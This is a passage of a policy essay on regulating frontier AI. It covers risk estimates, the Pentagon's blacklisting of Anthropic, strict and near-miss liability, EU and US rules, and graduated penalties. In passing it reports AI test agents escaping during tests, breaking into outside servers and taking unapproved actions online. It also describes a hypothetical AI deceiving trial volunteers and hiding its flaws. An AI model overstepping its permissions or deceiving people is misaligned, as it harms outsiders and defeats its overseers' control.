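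Uncertainty about *p* is harder to handle. Suppose nine experts out of ten put it at 1% and the tenth puts it at 41%. The median is 1%, at which the restriction in the first row saves nobody. The average is 5%, at which it saves 164 million. If all ten are equally credible, the average is the right number to use, but a government that always used it would let one alarmed expert in ten settle the policy. It should examine that expert's reasons closely before following or ignoring him. It should also take into account that it can't reverse extinction but can lift an unnecessary ban, although that may be politically difficult.

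Money is missing as well, and Jones's figures provide a rough way to add it. He takes the value of a statistical life in the United States to be about $10 million, which means that people would pay about $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. On that scale, the worldwide restriction in the first row is worth about $200,000 to each American, or five years' consumption, because it reduces the chance of death by two percentage points. (For such a large risk people would actually pay somewhat less, because they would run out of money.)

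If a ten-year delay lowered growth by one percentage point a year, the total loss over the decade would equal about eight months of consumption at today's level. If it lowered growth from Jones's 10% to the usual 2%, the loss would equal more than six years of consumption. So the lost income could outweigh the added safety only if AI produced growth far beyond anything the United States has sustained. Even then, most of the loss would fall on people much richer than today's Americans. In a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Jones pointed out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

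### The danger of giving governments security powers

A government that has the powers to restrict AI could also use them for other purposes. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracking sales, monitoring electricity use and relying on informants. Inspectors would have continuing access to data centres, and officials would interview researchers and forbid some work on algorithms. The largest group of chips allowed outside a monitored facility cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would cover many universities and medium-sized companies.

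Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule. They think the present course opens more, because governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and repression. They may be right, but even if the treaty prevented those abuses, it could enable others. Officials who decide which research is dangerous can favour their friends, and a ministry that inspects every large computer can learn a great deal about its critics.

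The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is an example of a government using a security power against a domestic AI company that meant no harm. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for anything lawful. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control, because it thought Claude wasn't safe for either.

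Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March. This account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

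The Pentagon's stated reason was that it couldn't trust Anthropic to leave its models intact. It cited the company's increasingly hostile behaviour in the press, and argued at first that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after delivering them. It later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

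In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had no rational basis for the designation. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company immediately afterwards, which it would have been unlikely to do if it suspected the company of sabotage. An earlier ruling in the case, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, also found that the Pentagon had ignored a legal duty to consider less intrusive measures.

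Anthropic lost a second case in Washington because the Pentagon had also used a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, to designate it a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*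 (2026).

AFPI, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, makes the serious argument that a company may refuse military business but can't expect to become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Elected governments should decide how their armies fight. But the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere without trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers, as the company's lawyer told the appeals court in May. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

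The appeals court's reasoning closely resembles the case for restricting dangerous AI whatever its developer intends. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now reach American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Anthropic told the court in October that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

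A rule that ignores motive is easier to apply to a well-meaning AI developer, but it also removes a protection for companies that have merely annoyed the government. The Pentagon used such a rule against Anthropic for insisting on two safety limits. Foretek (2026) reports, in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, that a think tank aligned with Trump has cited Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI to support the designation. Other developers may decide to say less about the risks of their work.

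The damage to Anthropic has been limited so far. The September ruling covers defence work and doesn't bar the company from working with the rest of the government. Anthropic had warned of cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but its share sale in November still succeeded. A smaller company might not have survived a six-month wait for a favourable judgment. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned several similar rulings since 2018.

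Congress could reduce the risk of abuse in a future AI law without requiring proof of bad intent. The law could base restrictions on published technical tests, not on an agency's general distrust of a company. It could require a judge to hold a hearing before a restriction takes effect, or within days afterward in an emergency. It could also bar any department that buys the company's products from making the decision. The Pentagon wanted Claude for its own use, so it had a motive for punishing Anthropic that was unrelated to how dangerous the model was.

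## Can liability, licensing and resilience do the job instead?

A California judge found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it labeled the company a security risk. A safety regulator can also restrict a company that means no harm, but it normally has to publish its standards, give reasons and defend its decisions on appeal. Those safeguards are a good reason for anyone who fears the abuse of security powers to prefer treating AI as a hazardous industry.

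Aviation is the best evidence that this approach can work. Airlines want profits and manufacturers compete fiercely, yet from February 2009 to January 2025 no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. Regulators helped achieve this by certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating accidents, and they rarely needed to send anyone to prison. But they had also learned from hundreds of earlier crashes, all small enough that plenty of people were left to investigate them. The same methods may not work for AI if its worst failure comes without smaller ones first.

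### Making developers pay

Someone hurt by an AI system can already sue the developer, but under ordinary negligence law they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a man runs you over in a large SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether his trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had run the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have trained the model at all.

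Weil wants courts to hold AI developers strictly liable, as they do people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A developer would then pay for the harm however careful it had been, so it would have to consider whether the whole project was worth the risk. He thinks this would slow AI only where the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is where society should want developers to slow down.

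Courts may not impose strict liability on AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think frontier AI could conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, because few firms develop it and the risks may be unusually large. But they point out that judges rarely add to the list of such activities, and usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object it has already sold.

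A legislature could settle the matter. Model legislation that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 would make frontier developers strictly liable if their AI models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own, and couldn't use contracts to shift liability to its customers. If it released a model for anyone to download and modify, it would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for the next five years.

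The model bill is nearly the opposite of the Illinois proposal, which would shield developers from lawsuits over disasters they didn't cause recklessly. But the model bill would add nothing in cases like the break-ins of 2026, because none of them is known to have caused harm on that scale.

### Charging for near misses

Weil would use smaller incidents to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, struggling to find volunteers, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The company didn't want the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have hidden the flaw until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the company pay for the injuries, plus punitive damages based on the risk it ran of causing a disaster too large for any company or insurer to cover.

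Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, more than any developer could pay. The expected harm from the release is $100 million. Now suppose that near misses are 1,000 times as common as catastrophes, so the release has a 1% chance of causing a near miss. If a court awarded $10 billion for each near miss, the developer's expected bill would be $100 million, equal to the expected harm. In general, the award should be the harm from a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe.

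The table uses the same value of a life.

| Possible catastrophe | Total harm | Award if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | Award if there are 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 100 million deaths | $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Human extinction | $82,000 trillion | $82 trillion | $8,200 trillion |

If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, the method works properly in only one of these six cases. Covering extinction would require 820,000 near misses for every extinction. Weil himself says that punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme risks if warnings are rare, and that governments might then need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do medicines.

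American law is another obstacle. Courts mostly reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. Hugging Face's losses from the OpenAI break-in were presumably tiny compared with the risk that Weil would want damages to reflect. His best precedent is a 1993 case in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

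A jury would also have to estimate the risk. The specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than the superforecasters did, so the award could differ by the same factor depending on whose estimate the jury used. A near miss also leads to a lawsuit only if the victim hears about it. The two victims of Anthropic's agents whom the company managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, and a developer facing a $10 billion award would have a strong reason not to tell its victims.

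Near-miss damages would still improve on the present law. They would give insurers a reason to study how AI systems fail, and would make a developer take small failures seriously. But they would work best for moderately large disasters with frequent warnings.

### When nobody can pay or sue

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why lawsuits are enough for some dangers but not others. He considered who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

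Two of these considerations favour liability. A company usually understands its own work better than an official does, which is certainly true in AI, and courts cost nothing when no harm occurs. But a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can halve the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $50 billion a year to society. But the developer can't lose more than its $100 billion, so the precaution is worth at most $500 million a year to it, and it would refuse to spend even $1 billion a year.

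Even a very high share price wouldn't help the victims much, because most of that value would vanish on the day of the disaster.

Developers may also escape lawsuits. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even when an AI system causes less harm, the victim may not know it was involved. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, a woman whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. When victims do sue, courts sometimes limit a company's liability because they think an enormous bill would be unfair. A final judgment can take years or even decades. Most cases settle before then, and a settlement needn't reflect the danger to anyone but the plaintiff.

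American nuclear law partly solves the problem of payment with a shared fund. After a serious accident at any plant, every reactor operator must contribute, up to a combined total of about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch their rivals' safety as well as their own. Weil objects that nuclear law caps liability, so it compensates victims without making operators pay for the full risk. The Fukushima disaster cost several times as much as the American fund could provide.

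Damages would also have little effect on a government laboratory, because governments are often immune from lawsuits and their officials worry more about politics than about paying compensation with public money. This matters for AI because the British government's test agents took unapproved actions on the live internet in July 2026.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one. They would rather have both, because courts can adapt to new dangers without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. The two also reinforce each other. If a company breaks a safety rule and somebody gets hurt, a court will treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence.

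### What the European Union can do now

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more. For a developer with sales of $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion. The Commission has to show only that the developer broke the rules negligently, so it could punish carelessness without proving that anyone knew of the danger.

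The AI incidents of 2026 are its first big test. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their agents' break-ins, including whether any European organisations were affected. Bloomberg reports that it could open formal proceedings in December, though the decision may slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said on the record only that the Commission was studying the companies' answers.

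The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission could reply that the break-ins show that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. It might also point out that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, although the companies hadn't planned to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

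If the companies win this argument, European lawmakers should change the exemption. The exemption makes sense for a laboratory experiment that can't hurt outsiders. But a frontier developer may run its most capable system internally for months before release, and a regulator that must wait for release can't do anything about an escape during that time.

### American rules so far

American states have gone furthest with transparency. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill. In California a developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. These laws don't let officials stop a dangerous model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study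 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and would fine them up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A year of maximum fines for one violation would equal about 0.6% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $60 billion.

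The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, although people could still sue under ordinary state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because of its limits on state laws. In July its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that after the midterm elections Trahan was rewriting that bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

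A group of senators has considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. In September, the senators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and hadn't published a text.

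The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which frontier developers should monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee these efforts. These measures are sensible and would have helped in July, but the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

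### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stricter federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

Under Amodei's plan, a developer would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed private firms would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Developers would also have to meet set safety standards before making their models much more capable. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that a company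 would still be liable for harm even if it followed all these rules.

The most original part of the plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build the next one. If building a model takes four months, a 90-day wait lengthens each generation to about seven months. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the same wait lengthens each generation to about four. However fast building becomes, a developer could produce at most four generations a year, each with the help of the last. The rule would therefore slow development most if AI began to improve itself very quickly, though it wouldn't limit the size of each improvement.

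Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow parts of the plan. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model do what people intend). It also plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, which would hardly limit the pace of development because it would allow up to 26 generations a year.

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

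They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and a lower score is better. Measuring it takes little compute and can be done during training, so a limit could take effect before a dangerous model was finished. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. This kind of training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

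| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Withdraw it from the European market |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, with its safety rules now in the FRONTIER Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Block its release |
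| Amodei's plan | Outline | Block its training or release |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Outline | Whatever the companies agree |

### Are companies writing their own rules?

Critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says that the waiting periods are too short and that the plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that approving models one at a time can't work because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do later. In their view, companies would carry on dangerously with government approval. Common Dreams reports these criticisms and Representative Greg Casar's renewed call for a complete ban.

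Westover and Sheffield are right about the state of the tests, since Anthropic's checks missed the behaviour behind its worst intrusion. But their objection applies less to rules that don't depend on predicting a model's behaviour. An inspector can check whether a company has waited 90 days, switched on its monitoring software and let the evaluators in without knowing how dangerous the model is.

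Charlie Bullock likes much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its proposals, a complaint that is harder to answer. The only federal bill the company had promoted by then was its October draft, which would let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his new plan one of his main priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying during the next Congress will show whether Bullock is right.

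OpenAI has proposed weak rules too. Its June 2026 governance plan includes an outside evaluator that can't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

Companies can reasonably suggest rules, because they know the technology best. Lawmakers can judge a suggestion by asking when it would have stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do. The White House accord and a 14-day wait do poorly on this test. The power to block training does better, if officials have the staff and the courage to use it against companies on which much of the stock market depends.

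### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who distrust estimates of extinction risk, think governments should concentrate less on controlling models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies may improve quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories take decades to reorganise their work around them, which leaves time to fix problems.

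They particularly oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences for developers, bans on publishing models and some export controls. They argue that such limits are very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. The limits also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone at once. A society that relies on keeping AI away from attackers may also neglect its other defences and be helpless when an attacker finally gets it.

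They would rather strengthen those other defences. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can catch the phishing email. Software companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders for dangerous sequences. These measures help against human attackers as well as AI, and governments can adopt them without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

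Narayanan and Kapoor later accepted that their view has limits. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had predicted superintelligence within a few years. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that governments should watch for a secret, very rapid acceleration of AI research. They also agreed that AI that could do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

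Resilience works only for failures that people survive. A hospital with paper records and a spare generator can get through a cyberattack and be better prepared for the next one. That kind of preparation would do little against an AI system that had already taken control of the power grid, the factories and the weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a system could get that far only after people had spent years handing power to it, which would give everyone else time to object. They may be right about hospitals and banks, but AI developers are adopting AI much faster than anyone else. By June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and the July break-ins didn't depend on adoption by customers.

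The case for resilience is strongest as an argument against relying on control alone. Licensing can't undo the theft of a model, so governments will need the filters and backups whatever else they do. Resilience is also cheap compared with a halt to AI development. It can reduce the damage from many possible disasters but does little about the most extreme ones.

### Harsher penalties for defined events

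A government can use ordinary regulation and reserve some of the harsher tools for companies that defy regulators. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described the general approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts with advice and warnings, moves on to fines if those fail, and ends with prosecution or the loss of a licence. Most companies cooperate early because they know the penalties will get harsher if they don't.

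For AI, the law could specify in advance which events justify each step.

| Event | What the government must prove | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails a published safety test | The test result | An order to hold it back until the developer fixes it, with no penalty |
| A company misses a deadline to report an incident | It knew of the incident and didn't report it in time | A fine, and outside monitors at the company's expense |
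| Someone hides an incident or falsifies records | He knew what he was concealing | Prosecution and a ban from the industry |
| A company runs a system after an order to stop | It received the order and carried on | Seizure of the computers, and prison for whoever decided |
| A company moves the forbidden work abroad | It knew of the order and moved the work to avoid it | Sanctions and an end to chip exports |

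A stop order would remove much of the difficulty of proving recklessness. The prosecutor would have to prove only that someone received the order and ignored it, without needing experts to argue about the size of the risk. An executive who sincerely believed his model was safe could appeal, but if he ran it in the meantime, his good intentions would be no defense. He would be guilty of knowingly defying the order, which is a lesser crime than knowingly causing a catastrophe.

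If the law had required OpenAI to report within a day of its staff seeing agents get online in May, a regulator could have ordered the company not to run such agents again without monitoring. The people who restarted the tests in July would have known about a legal order, even if they hadn't heard what their colleagues saw, and would probably have obeyed it.

Parts of this design already exist. The Great American AI Act draft would require officials to refer a violation to the attorney general if it involved imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Since 2002, federal law has allowed up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. An executive who deleted the logs of an agent's escape for that purpose could be charged under this law. Governments could also apply the idea to each other, much as nuclear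 inspectors can report missing plutonium without proving that anyone wanted a bomb.

The penalties for concealment would work best alongside protection for companies that report promptly, as in Danish aviation. A judge should review a stop order within days, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how an official might misuse one.

The design still depends on a regulator learning of the danger in time to issue an order. If a system escaped during its first training run and did irreversible damage, the company would not have violated any order. The law would therefore have to require companies to get permission before the largest training runs and before tests of hacking agents. A company that started without permission would then be defying the law, whatever it hoped to build.
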